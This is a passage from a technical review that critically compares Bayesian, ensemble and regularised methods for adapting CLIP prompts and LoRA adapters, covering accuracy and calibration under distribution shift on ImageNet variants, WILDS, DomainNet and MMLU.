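| Same averages, calculated as for MaPLe | 84.93 | 74.49 | 79.37 | +0.15 |
| SUN397 corrected | 83.99 | 74.49 | 78.96 | +0.56 |
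| Aircraft score also replaced by unadapted CLIP's | 83.99 | 75.64 | 79.60 | −0.08 |
| Published by Khattak and colleagues | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 | −0.45 |

Without SUN397 and FGVCAircraft, MaPLe with ReBaPL leads PromptSRC by 0.18 points on the remaining nine datasets. The printed ranking is therefore unreliable, and the two methods are too close to separate. They also start from different prompt designs, so a cleaner test would add ReBaPL to PromptSRC, keep PromptSRC's penalties, and check whether averaging still helps.

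MMRL with ReBaPL scores 81.38, which is higher than PromptSRC's score under every version of the calculation. But so is the score of MMRL alone, so this does not show that posterior sampling is needed to beat PromptSRC.

### MMRL and its successor

MMRL keeps the features that it adapts to the task partly separate from those that preserve CLIP's knowledge. It starts with a small set of trainable vectors and maps them into extra inputs for the upper layers of both encoders. Each image then has two feature vectors. One, $f_r$, comes from the new inputs and can adapt freely. The other, $f_c$, is CLIP's usual image feature, which MMRL keeps close to its original value. Guo and Gu train with the loss

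$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(f_c)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(f_r)+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{image}}+\mathcal L_{\text{text}}),$$

where the last two terms increase as the angle between the adapted and original CLIP vectors grows.

For base classes, MMRL averages the probabilities from the two features with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For novel classes, it uses only $f_c$, the more strongly regularised feature. This requires knowing whether a test class is base or novel, which the base-to-novel protocol allows. A single setting of MMRL's parameters thus already combines two predictions on base classes.

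This design may help explain why ReBaPL improves MMRL less than it improves MaPLe. If the penalty keeps every sample's $f_c$ and class vectors close to CLIP's, the samples' predictions for novel classes can vary less. However, the sampling procedure also differs. Bendou and colleagues begin each MMRL cycle with the ordinary optimiser AdamW and switch to SGHMC only for the final steps, so comparing the two gains does not isolate the effect of regularisation.

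MMRL scored slightly lower in the rerun than it did originally. *MMRL++* (2025), which describes a successor with fewer trainable parameters, reports gains of 2.33 points on base classes, 1.52 on novel classes and 1.90 in the harmonic mean. If these are gains over MMA, an adapter method that scored 83.20, 76.80 and 79.87, then MMRL++ scored 85.53, 78.32 and 81.77. MMRL's reported scores are 0.15 points higher than MMRL++'s on base classes and 1.16 lower on novel classes, which would make them 85.68 and 77.16.

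| Method | Base | Novel | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRL, rerun | 85.54 | 76.52 | 80.78 |
| MMRL, original | 85.68 | 77.16 | 81.20 |
| MMRL + ReBaPL | 85.74 | 77.44 | 81.38 |
| MMRL++, original | 85.53 | 78.32 | 81.77 |

Compared with MMRL's original score, ReBaPL's gain is only 0.18 points. MMRL++ beats ReBaPL by 0.88 points on novel classes and needs only one set of parameters. Comparisons between laboratories are less reliable than ReBaPL's comparison with its own rerun, since hardware and random seeds differ. Still, improving the regularised model appears to have helped at least as much as sampling around it, while requiring less computation for prediction.

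*ProCAP* (2026) adds probabilistic prompts to MaPLe's approach and keeps CLIP's weights frozen. MaPLe computes its image prompts from its text prompts, whereas ProCAP passes information in both directions through attention layers at several depths. This change could improve results even with a single deterministic prompt, so measuring the contribution of the probabilistic part would require a comparison with a regularised, deterministic version that has the same attention layers.

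## Does it help on new image domains and real-world data?

Unlike the base-to-novel test, which changes the classes but keeps the style of the images much the same, other tests keep the classes and change the images, or apply a model to data from a different place or time. Averaging adds less than a point in these tests for CLIP prompts on variants of ImageNet, and often around three points for fine-tuned image networks. The gains are often about as large on familiar data, which suggests that averaging improves the model generally rather than specifically protecting it against shift.

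### Prompts trained on ImageNet

A common test is to train a prompt on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then apply it to four variants of the dataset. *Cross-Modal Concept Learning and Inference for Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes them. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 ordinary photographs from a new source, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of the classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions.

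Bendou and colleagues reran MaPLe, MMRL and PromptSRC on this test. They also ran MaPLe and MMRL with ReBaPL, their cyclical sampler with repulsion. The table shows accuracy in percent. The published MaPLe scores are as listed in *APLe* (2024), a paper on a related prompt method, and the published PromptSRC scores are from Khattak and colleagues.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Mean of the four variants |
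|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 66.73 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 | 57.18 |
| MaPLe, rerun | 67.96 | 61.57 | 47.70 | 48.80 | 75.33 | 58.35 |
| MaPLe + ReBaPL | 68.66 | 62.30 | 48.50 | 49.73 | 75.40 | 58.98 |
| MMRL, rerun | 70.13 | 62.20 | 47.80 | 48.90 | 75.03 | 58.48 |
| MMRL + ReBaPL | 71.00 | 62.50 | 48.40 | 49.63 | 75.63 | 59.04 |
| PromptSRC, rerun | 68.96 | 62.50 | 48.60 | 49.63 | 75.77 | 59.13 |
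| MaPLe, published | 70.72 | 64.07 | 49.15 | 50.90 | 76.98 | 60.28 |
| PromptSRC, published | 71.27 | 64.35 | 49.55 | 50.90 | 77.80 | 60.65 |

ReBaPL improves both MaPLe and MMRL on all four ImageNet variants, by between 0.07 and 0.93 points. The mean gain is 0.63 points for MaPLe and 0.56 for MMRL. The gains are slightly larger on ImageNet itself, where there is no distribution shift, at 0.70 and 0.87 points. If averaging mainly cancelled errors that appear only on unfamiliar images, the gains should be larger on the variants than on ImageNet.

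The rerun of PromptSRC has a higher mean on the variants than either ReBaPL version, though it leads MMRL with ReBaPL by only 0.09 points. On this test, a single regularised setting therefore does at least as well as three sampled prompts.

The rerun baselines are also weak. MaPLe's rerun averages 1.93 points below its published result, which is three times ReBaPL's gain. Even with ReBaPL, MaPLe remains below its published result on every variant. PromptSRC's rerun averages 1.53 points below its published mean.

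Another recent study, *AmPLe* (2025), came much closer to MaPLe's published scores. It builds an ensemble of prompts on MaPLe, and its reported gains imply baseline scores of 63.7 on V2, 48.9 on Sketch and 77.1 on R, so the published scores are probably reproducible. The ensemble improved on these baselines by 0.7, 1.5 and 0.8 points, but it scored 48.93 on ImageNet-A, about two points below MaPLe's published result.

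MaPLe's rerun is 2.8 points below its published accuracy on ImageNet. This weak baseline does not invalidate a comparison made with the same seeds and hardware, but it leaves more room for improvement. The rerun may not have fully learned the training task, in which case ReBaPL's extra passes through the data could help for reasons unrelated to averaging. Bendou and colleagues tested longer training of ordinary MaPLe only on Flowers102, where it lowered accuracy on new classes.

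### Ten other datasets

The cross-dataset test applies the same ImageNet-trained prompts to the ten other datasets from the base-to-novel test. The case for ReBaPL is stronger here. It raises MaPLe's average by 1.14 points, from 65.63 to 66.77 percent, and MMRL's by 0.75 points, from 66.87 to 67.62 percent. MMRL improves on all ten datasets, while MaPLe improves on nine and loses 0.03 points on DTD, a texture dataset.

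This time, ReBaPL's gain over the MaPLe rerun is larger than the rerun's shortfall from the published result. *MaPLe* (2022) reports an average of 66.30 percent, while the rerun averages 65.63 and MaPLe with ReBaPL averages 66.77. PromptSRC's rerun averages only 65.50.

As in the base-to-novel test, much of the gain comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. MaPLe gains 5.20 points on it and MMRL 3.14, which is 45 and 42 percent of their total gains, respectively. Without EuroSAT, their average gains shrink to 0.69 and 0.48 points. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a change in how a prompt works with one or two class names can move accuracy by several points.

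The improvements on separate datasets are also not independent evidence, because the same few ImageNet-trained prompts produce every score. One lucky training run could raise many of them together. Bendou and colleagues again do not report the variation between seeds or results for an ensemble of three ordinary runs.

### How new are these images to CLIP?

Even when a prompt is trained only on photographs, CLIP itself was probably trained on sketches, because its training pairs came from the internet, which has plenty of sketches, paintings and cartoons. Without any adaptation, CLIP scores 74.0 percent on ImageNet-R and 66.7 percent on ImageNet. ImageNet-R has fewer classes, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that artistic images are outside CLIP's training distribution.

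If CLIP's pretraining data included some of the test images, its accuracy on them may be inflated. A single prompt and an average of prompts use the same frozen weights, so this affects both in much the same way, and the difference between them may still be informative. If the pretraining data included only similar images, the scores are not inflated in that way, but the test, like the base-to-novel test, mainly measures how well adaptation preserves what CLIP learned in pretraining.

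That favours methods that stay close to CLIP, and may partly explain PromptSRC's strong results. Where CLIP's own features are poor, staying close to them should help less, and averaging might help more. ReBaPL's large gain on EuroSAT fits this idea, because MaPLe scores only 45.7 percent there when rerun. But MaPLe does even worse on FGVCAircraft, at 23.2 percent, and the gain there is only 1.14 points. Data that are rare online, such as microscope slides, would be a better test.

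### Shifts from real applications

Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, the collection of real-world shifts:

- **PovertyMap:** estimate the wealth of an area in Africa from satellite images. The score is the correlation with measured wealth, for urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.
- **iWildCam:** recognise 182 animal species in photographs from cameras at new locations. The score, macro F1, combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and gives every species equal weight.
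- **FMoW:** classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- **RxRx1:** identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, using images from new laboratory batches.
- **CivilComments:** detect toxic comments. The score is accuracy for the demographic group on which the model does worst.
- **Amazon:** predict star ratings from new reviewers' texts. The score is accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

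The PovertyMap model was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The other image tasks used fine-tuned convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, and both text tasks used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The single-setting baseline, called MAP, used the training settings recommended for WILDS.

The study compared this baseline with Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, Laplace, SVGD and three kinds of variational inference. One of these, Bayes by Backprop (BBB), learns an independent Gaussian for each weight. iVON uses the same kind of Gaussian but a different optimiser, and Rank-1 VI multiplies each weight matrix by a random matrix of rank one. In the fine-tuning tasks, Laplace, BBB and iVON treated only the last layer as random. Predictions used ten posterior samples.

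For nearly every method, Seligmann and colleagues also combined several independent runs into an ensemble. A "deep ensemble" combines ordinary single-setting runs, MultiSWAG combines SWAG runs, and MultiBBB combines BBB runs. Most ensembles had five members. The table gives each dataset's own score on shifted data, and higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | MAP | Deep ensemble | SWAG | MultiSWAG | BBB | MultiBBB |
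|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.473 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.518 |
| iWildCam | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.337 | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| FMoW | 0.310 | 0.342 | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.306 | 0.339 |
| RxRx1 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.038 | – |
| CivilComments | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.448 | 0.429 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| Amazon | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.436 | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.533 |

### Image tasks

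On all four image tasks, an ensemble of ordinary runs beat a single run by three to four points, even when all the members started from the same ImageNet checkpoint and differed only in a new random last layer and the randomness of training. On PovertyMap, the uncertainty is too large for the difference to be significant. On iWildCam and FMoW, these ensembles were competitive with the best entries on the WILDS leaderboard as of August 2023, some of which used algorithms designed for distribution shift.

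The Bayesian parts added much less. MultiSWAG beat the deep ensemble by 2.5 points on iWildCam, but they were within a point of each other on the other three datasets. A single last-layer posterior was no more accurate than MAP on FMoW, and BBB was less than half as accurate as MAP on RxRx1. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that Bayesian fine-tuning of the last layers gives a significant boost, but on images most of the accuracy gain came from combining whole networks.

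Repulsion between particles did not help SVGD on the fine-tuned image tasks. Its accuracy was close to that of a single network (0.310 on FMoW and 0.081 on RxRx1), although it combines several particles and took five to nine times as long to train. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that the repulsion pushed the particles away from the good pretrained solution.

Where the results allow a comparison, ensembling helped about as much on familiar data as on new data. On RxRx1, the deep ensemble raised accuracy from 10.5 to 15.6 percent on familiar batches and from 8.3 to 12.2 percent on new ones. On PovertyMap, the correlation rose by 0.030 on familiar data and 0.033 on shifted data. The iWildCam results can't be used for this comparison because the study lists almost the same ensemble scores for familiar images as for new locations, probably by mistake.

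The error bars on the ensembles are also too narrow. To save computation, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks for most tasks and formed each ensemble of five by leaving out a different one, so any two ensembles shared four members.

### Calibration on WILDS

Ensembling improved calibration on the image tasks even more clearly than it improved accuracy. The table gives ECE (lower is better) on shifted data. FMoW's figures are for the worst region and CivilComments' for the worst group. The table omits PovertyMap, which needs a different measure because its target is a number rather than a class.

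| Dataset | MAP | Deep ensemble | SWAG | MultiSWAG | BBB | MultiBBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.140 | 0.019 | 0.117 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| FMoW | 0.526 | 0.271 | 0.501 | 0.270 | 0.448 | 0.233 |
| RxRx1 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.085 | 0.045 | – |
| CivilComments | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.362 | 0.338 |
| Amazon | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.105 |

In FMoW's worst region, the deep ensemble was badly overconfident, but much less so than the single network. The single network was right 31 percent of the time with a mean confidence of about 84 percent, while the ensemble was right 34 percent of the time with a mean confidence of 61 percent.

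Averaging mostly helps calibration by lowering confidence, so it can make calibration worse when a model is already underconfident. SWAG was slightly underconfident on Amazon, and combining several SWAG runs made this worse, raising ECE from 0.032 to 0.040. BBB had the best calibration in the RxRx1 row, but its accuracy was below 4 percent.

The study has no temperature-scaled baseline, so a single network with a fitted temperature might have achieved some of the improvement. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) had already included that comparison on five WILDS datasets, fitting a Laplace approximation to the last layer of networks trained by the WILDS team. This was much better calibrated than MAP, especially on shifted data, but only competitive with temperature scaling and deep ensembles. Its main advantage was that it added almost nothing to training or prediction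 time.

Laplace did less well in the later study. It had a low ECE of 0.053 on iWildCam, but its accuracy in FMoW's worst region was 21 percent, compared with 31 for MAP. On RxRx1 it scored only 1.0 percent with ten samples and 6.1 percent with a hundred, so much of the loss there came from sampling noise. On FMoW, raising the number to 1,000 recovered only three points. Daxberger and colleagues used a formula to approximate the average over the Gaussian, which avoids sampling noise. They also started from different trained networks, so the two studies do not test quite the same thing.

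### Text tasks

When DistilBERT was fine-tuned, however, deep ensembles were no more accurate than single models on either text task, while BBB gained 11.7 points on CivilComments' worst group and 7.4 points on Amazon. Rank-1 VI did about as well as BBB.

The ensemble members evidently made very similar predictions on CivilComments and Amazon. The gap between a single model's average NLL and the ensemble's, which grows with disagreement, was only 0.04 on CivilComments and 0.015 on Amazon, compared with 0.45 on iWildCam and about 1.5 on RxRx1. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned members all ended in the same mode. Short training does not explain the similarity, because the CivilComments models had 84,000 updates, close to the 97,000 for the iWildCam models.

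It is unclear whether BBB's success comes from averaging over a posterior. iVON fits the same kind of Gaussian to the same layer but scored 0.458 on Amazon, almost the same as MAP, so the way BBB trains the model seems to matter more than the type of posterior. BBB also raised average accuracy on Amazon slightly more for familiar reviewers (5.2 points) than for new ones (4.0 points). A prediction from the centre of BBB's Gaussian would show how much of the gain depends on averaging, but the study does not report one.

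Seligmann and colleagues tested two other explanations. MAP became more accurate on CivilComments with weaker weight decay, but BBB was still more accurate. SWAG and dropout performed close to MAP when restricted to the last layer of the Amazon model, so working on the last layer is not enough by itself to improve on MAP.

On CivilComments, BBB's gain may partly reflect a different balance of errors between groups, since accuracy over all comments was almost the same for MAP (91.6 percent) and BBB (91.8 percent). BBB's probabilities for the worst group were also poor, with an NLL of 2.19 compared with 1.46 for MAP. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every comment would give an NLL of 0.69, lower than that of any method in the study. SWAG came closer to this figure, with 0.87 for one run and 0.82 for several.

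Combining several BBB runs on Amazon raised average accuracy on new reviewers from 69.5 to 70.9 percent and lowered NLL from 0.90 to 0.75, the best result on that dataset. Ensembles therefore did not fail entirely on text. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT, which both text tasks used.

### Closeness to the posterior

Seligmann and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions with those of the HMC samples from Izmailov and colleagues. At the strongest level of corruption, an ensemble of iVON models came closest to HMC, with an average total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary deep ensemble. The iVON ensemble had an accuracy of 65.7 percent and an ECE of 0.025, while the deep ensemble had an accuracy of 73.3 percent and an ECE of 0.075. HMC itself had an accuracy of 59.2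 percent. In this comparison, closer agreement with the posterior went with better calibration but lower accuracy.

### Camelyon17 and Bella

Seligmann and colleagues set aside one WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, because of batch normalisation. The task is to find tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital absent from training. During training, batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. At test time it normally uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit if the new hospital's slides look different. When they used the statistics of each test batch instead, the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals disappeared.

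Doan and colleagues tested Bella, their method for training several LoRA adapters with SVGD, on Camelyon17. Bella and the baselines all used CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, a transformer without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation cannot explain the differences between methods. However, high accuracy on Camelyon17 with this encoder is weak evidence of robustness, because the encoder avoids the batch normalisation problem that lowers many other networks' scores.

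The study also trained models on photographs from DomainNet and tested them on its clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four new styles for DomainNet. The CIFAR-10-C results are for the strongest corruptions.

| Models | Camelyon17 | DomainNet photographs | DomainNet new styles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fully fine-tuned | 90.3 | 74.6 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 78.5 |
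| Five, fully fine-tuned | 93.3 | 85.1 | 53.4 | 97.3 | 84.6 |
| Five, fully fine-tuned with SVGD | 94.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 97.6 | 86.8 |
| Laplace around one adapter | 91.6 | 83.0 | 46.6 | 94.0 | 70.8 |
| Five adapters | 93.1 | 82.7 | 49.1 | 97.3 | 82.2 |
| Five adapters with SVGD (Bella) | 93.6 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 97.6 | 83.8 |

Bella beats the single model on every test while training 1.6 percent as many parameters. But the single model is fully fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of using adapters. The tests don't include a single well-regularised adapter. The closest substitute is the Laplace approximation around one adapter, which achieves most of Bella's gain on DomainNet's photographs but almost none on the new styles.

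The effect of averaging is easier to isolate by comparing one fully fine-tuned model with five. Using five models gains 3.0 points on Camelyon17 and 7.2 on DomainNet's new styles, but 10.5 on DomainNet's familiar photographs. The same comparison gives only 2.1 points on ImageNet, so the single DomainNet model may have trained badly. Elsewhere, the paper reports that model's accuracy as 69.8 percent, with a spread of 4.9 points.

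CIFAR-10-C provides better evidence that averaging can help specifically under shift. Averaging five fully fine-tuned models improves accuracy over a single model by only 0.4 points on clean images but by about 6 points on corrupted ones. Accuracy on clean images is already near perfect, which leaves little room for improvement, but averaging also removes a larger share of the errors on corrupted images (about 28 percent, compared with about 13 percent on clean ones). The Laplace approximation scores worse than the single model on the corrupted images, so not every approximate posterior provides this benefit.

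Repulsion looks more useful on DomainNet and CIFAR-10-C than on WILDS. Training adapters jointly with SVGD rather than separately adds 2.8 points on DomainNet's new styles, 1.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset. The Camelyon17 difference is well within the reported spread of about 1.3 points.

Choices unrelated to averaging, such as where adapters are placed, can affect accuracy more than averaging does. In an additional Camelyon17 experiment, Doan and colleagues kept five particles and changed only which layers had adapters. Accuracy ranged from 91.4 percent with adapters in the upper half of the network to 95.8 percent with adapters in one type of layer throughout. This 4.4-point range is larger than Bella's lead over the single model.

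Bella modestly improved calibration, lowering ECE from 6.4 to 5.3 percent on Camelyon17 and from 7.9 to 5.8 percent on DomainNet. SGLD did better on both, at 5.2 and 4.6 percent. Doan and colleagues do not report temperature scaling, so it is unclear from these figures whether the improvement required averaging.

The largest model in the study was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. On yes-or-no questions, the single model scored 91.6 percent, an ensemble of adapters 91.2 percent and Bella 92.5 percent. The ranking was the same for questions with a numerical answer. As with DistilBERT, an ordinary ensemble did not improve accuracy, but these questions came from a standard dataset with no deliberate distribution shift.

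## Does it help language models on new subjects and formats?

Most tests of Bayesian adapters for language models use multiple-choice questions. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter, so averaging the predictions of ten adapters means averaging ten probabilities for each letter. On unfamiliar subjects, averaging usually makes the model's confidence more reliable but changes average accuracy by only about a percentage point. Fitting a single temperature often improves reliability just as much.

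### Llama-2-7B on ARC and MMLU

The usual test comes from Yang and colleagues' work on Laplace-LoRA. They trained an adapter on OpenBookQA, which has 4,957 training questions about elementary science, and tested it on other collections. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge also contain school science questions, so the shift is small. MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, including some far from the training data, such as law.

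Onal and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B in 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent and the mean NLL over the four test sets. SWA is the single adapter at the centre of SWAG's Gaussian. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG each combine five training runs.

| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 60.2 | 50.7 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 1.20 |
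| Five ordinary adapters | 60.6 | 50.4 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 1.20 |
| SWA | 66.5 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 46.2 | 2.06 |
| SWAG | 64.6 | 53.5 | 40.1 | 44.1 | 1.39 |
| MultiSWA | 68.4 | 58.1 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 1.41 |
| MultiSWAG | 67.4 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 1.18 |

MultiSWAG beats the ordinary adapter by 6.2 points on average, but not because it samples from the Gaussian. SWA alone gains 5.3 points, and sampling around the SWA solution reduces that gain by 1.7 points. Sampling does improve the NLL, which SWA had made much worse, but MultiSWAG's NLL is still hardly better than that of one ordinary adapter. Onal and colleagues also found no clear trend in calibration on shifted data.

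The baseline is also weak on ARC. *Bayesian-LoRA*'s ordinary adapter for the same model has almost the same accuracy on OpenBookQA (77.7 percent, against 77.9 here) but scores 77.7 percent on ARC-Easy, nine points above MultiSWA. SWA's higher accuracy and much higher NLL may also have a simpler explanation: it trained harder on the same questions than the ordinary adapter did.

Onal and colleagues also tested how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. A random ARC-Easy question had higher entropy than a random OpenBookQA question 78 percent of the time with the ordinary adapter and 94 percent of the time with an ensemble of ordinary adapters. This difference is hard to reconcile with the ensemble's NLL, which equals the single adapter's on all four shifted sets and suggests that the members' predictions hardly differed.

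### Bayesian-LoRA's results

*Bayesian-LoRA* used the same training set and base model, and tested on six shifted sets with three seeds. Its method averages four samples. The last column of the table is the mean accuracy over the six sets.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-C | ARC-E | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 77.7 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 48.3 | 52.4 |
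| LoRA, temperature-scaled | 77.7 | 68.0 | 76.7 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 53.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| BLoB | 81.5 | 67.7 | 76.3 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 47.3 | 52.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 46.3 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

The method has the best accuracy on five of the six sets, though it ties with dropout on law. On engineering, it scores 3.7 points below ordinary LoRA. Its mean gain over LoRA falls from 3.9 points on OpenBookQA, the training task, to 1.0 point on the shifted sets, and BLoB's falls from 3.8 points to 0.2. Most of these methods' accuracy gains therefore don't carry over to the shifted sets.

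Even the one-point gain is uncertain. Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's answers, yet the LoRA rows with and without it differ by 3.2 points on engineering, so they must come from different training runs or checkpoints. *Bayesian-LoRA* leads the temperature-scaled row by only 0.5 points.

The calibration gains are much larger. Averaged over the six shifted sets, NLL falls from 1.77 for LoRA to 1.12, and ECE from 30.0 to 12.4 percent. Temperature scaling alone reaches 1.20 and 14.7 percent, achieving 88 percent of the NLL reduction. *Bayesian-LoRA* argues that a temperature fitted on familiar data no longer fits under a large shift. On the four MMLU subjects, its method has a lower mean ECE than temperature scaling (15.2 versus 18.2 percent), but the temperature-scaled results vary by about five points between seeds.

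The training recipe may contribute too, because *Bayesian-LoRA* trains with label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence even without a posterior. The paper states that all methods share the same settings, but its Laplace-LoRA accuracies on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, law and computer science are identical to those that Onal and colleagues copied from Yang and colleagues. At least those figures may therefore come from a different recipe.

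The ablation with near-zero variance matches ordinary LoRA in calibration as well as accuracy, with an ECE of 9.8 percent for both. In a further ablation with randomness but no normalising flow, accuracy on OpenBookQA rises from 77.8 to 79.0 percent, ECE falls to 5.8 percent and NLL falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Adding the flow raises accuracy to 81.6 percent and lowers NLL to 0.49 but leaves ECE almost unchanged. So randomness accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ECE, and the flow accounts for about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. These ablations used only OpenBookQA's own test questions. The paper also doesn't compare the average with a prediction from the centre of the trained posterior, so the benefit of randomness could come from training with noise rather than from averaging.

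### How much does fine-tuning add?

Samplawski and colleagues object to the datasets because a newer model can already answer most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, which leaves little for an adapter to learn and little uncertainty for a posterior over adapters to capture. Their benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, compares nine methods on Qwen3 models: LoRA with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten adapters, dropout, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. Every result is a mean over four seeds.

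The table shows how ordinary LoRA training changed the results of models with eight billion weights on six datasets. In Winogrande, the model picks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. MathVerse contains maths problems with diagrams, and SLAKE yes-or-no questions about radiology images. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model matches a plotted curve to one of four formulas.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
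|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande (640 training questions) | 51.1 | 76.0 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7 | 84.2 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SLAKE | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 67.3 | 96.6 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.75 | 4.76 |

Fine-tuning adds 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge, and Samplawski and colleagues found similar results on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. On MathVerse, it adds one point of accuracy but nearly triples the NLL, so the adapter mainly makes the model overconfident. A Bayesian method can look impressive on such a dataset just by correcting this overconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues describe the usual test as closer to compute-heavy calibration than to fine-tuning.

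### Qwen3 on five MMLU subjects

For the same reason, Samplawski and colleagues consider the step from OpenBookQA to MMLU a poor test of robustness, but they still report it for five model sizes. They used five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU: biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with the MMLU columns averaged over the subjects.

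| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | MMLU NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 92.4 | 67.6 | 0.218 | 1.24 |
| LoRA with weight decay | 92.5 | 67.4 | 0.215 | 1.19 |
| LoRA, temperature-scaled | 92.4 | 67.6 | 0.126 | 0.77 |
| Dropout | 92.4 | 67.8 | 0.219 | 1.25 |
| Ensemble of ten | 92.0 | 68.2 | 0.192 | 1.08 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 92.4 | 66.9 | 0.114 | 0.81 |
| TFB | 92.3 | 67.7 | 0.168 | 0.99 |
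| BLoB | 92.3 | 68.3 | 0.149 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 91.9 | 68.6 | 0.141 | 0.80 |

Accuracies on MMLU differ by less than two points. The corrected version has at most 100 questions per subject, so ScalaBL's one-point lead over LoRA is about five questions.

Calibration differs far more between the methods. ScalaBL cuts LoRA's NLL by about a third, but temperature scaling cuts it slightly more and needs only one forward pass. The temperature was fitted on 500 OpenBookQA validation questions, with no MMLU data, so in this case it carried over to new subjects quite well. The ECE figures are imprecise because spreading 100 questions over 15 bins leaves only a few in each. A perfectly calibrated model could easily score close to 0.1 by chance, so Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling may be about as well calibrated as this test can detect.

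The next table shows how the comparison changes with model size.

| Weights | Accuracy: LoRA | Ensemble | BLoB | ScalaBL | NLL: LoRA | Temperature-scaled | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.8 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.7 billion | 49.1 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 4 billion | 65.3 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
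| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.0 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

ScalaBL beats LoRA on accuracy at every size, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. All five models answered the same few hundred questions, so the results are not independent, but their consistency is some evidence of a real gain. On OpenBookQA, the training task, ScalaBL is less accurate than LoRA at three of the five sizes and level with it at another. Small losses on the training task and small gains elsewhere may simply reflect better regularisation. ScalaBL's samples differ only in a few numbers per layer, and the benchmark results do not include the accuracy of the posterior's centre on its own.

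Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL in the table for the three larger models and is close to the Bayesian methods for the two smaller ones. A user could also average first and then fit a temperature, but the benchmark does not include that combination.

At 14 billion weights, the ensemble's accuracy rises from 94.6 to 95.7 percent on OpenBookQA but falls by 1.7 points on MMLU. Its NLL on MMLU also falls, from 1.25 to 0.68. Taken at face value, averaging improves the model's confidence estimates but reduces its accuracy on the same shifted questions.

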